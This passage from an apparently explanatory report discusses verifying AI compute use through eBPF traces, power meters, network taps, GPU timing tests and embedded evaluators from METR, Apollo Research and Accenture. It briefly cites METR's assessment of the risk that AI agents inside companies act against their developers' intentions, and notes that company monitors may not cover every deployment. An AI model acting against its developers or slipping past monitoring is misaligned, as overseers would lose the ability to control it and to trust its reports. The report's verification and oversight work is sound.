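Kimpson, Baker and Graham object that such tests still run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. This is a weakness, but the tests are harder to falsify than a trace because the verifier checks the answer and measures the delay with its own clock. A late answer is more informative than a prompt one, though it may have an innocent cause such as a slow network. The tests can show which model of GPU produced the answer but can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, which is a problem for compute accounting because it depends on knowing which chip was free.

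### Evaluators inside the company

People can notice things that sensors miss, such as an undeclared second cluster. Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

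The published plans mainly concern model safety. METR's earlier work with four AI companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. The consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement doesn't list compute among the things to check, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

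Anthropic mentions compute in its October update as an example of information that may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this sensitivity as a reason for allowing evaluators deep access. The METR team may therefore see compute figures, but Anthropic doesn't say that anyone will verify them.

The public might not learn the result either. Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings. These could include a compute total, since Anthropic treats compute as commercially sensitive.

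Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) comes closest to what a verifier needs. It argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, such as whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. An evaluator who checked this could also find out which inference engines had no eBPF probes.

With suitable access, an evaluator could watch engineers install the probes, compare the list of monitored machines with the company's internal records, and ask staff about any gaps. This might expose a trace that leaves out a whole cluster, or one from an engine that serves no users. But the six members of Anthropic's METR team can't watch every machine all the time or count FLOPs by observation. They also work there with the company's permission, whereas a treaty inspector would have a right to be there.

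### What an eBPF trace would still add

None of these studies tests eBPF alongside outside checks, so its value there can only be inferred from what each method records. Its clearest use is to explain an outside measurement. A power meter measures the energy a machine used, while a trace can divide the same period into prefill and decode and show the batch sizes and the model's dimensions. If the meter recorded unusually high power at 3 a.m., the trace could show which declared process was responsible, or that no declared process was running.

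Traces could also make reruns easier. ProfInfer already records the batch size of each pass, which is one of the details needed for an exact rerun. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the host kernel for this number, because a false batch size could make the rerun's output differ from the recorded traffic.

Counting tokens is a weaker reason to use eBPF if network taps are in place, because the tapped traffic already contains the text. But the traffic doesn't show how much compute each token took. A detailed eBPF trace can record cached prompts and the rejected guesses of speculative decoding, so it could explain why two deployers that served the same number of tokens used different amounts of compute.

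A verifier might learn more from a trace and a power meter together than from either alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham use only total energy in their calculation, but they expect that a verifier could learn more from changes in power over time if the deployer committed to a schedule. An eBPF trace could give a detailed account of when the declared work ran. The deployer would have to hand over the trace, or at least a hash of it, before seeing the meter's readings, so that it couldn't adjust the trace to fit them.

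Embedded evaluators could use traces as well. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For a repeatable test, evaluators could watch engineers set up a machine, run a traced benchmark on it, and repeat the benchmark after each software update.

*AViD Workshop 2026* supports this kind of combination. It concludes that against state-level adversaries, evidence from trusted hardware inside the adversary's data centre is probably not enough alone, and that outside measurements make prohibited work harder to conceal. Suppose the taps record one billion tokens, but the meter shows more energy than those tokens should need. The trace might point to an innocent explanation, rejected guesses, which the verifier could test by rerunning a sample of the requests on its own machine.
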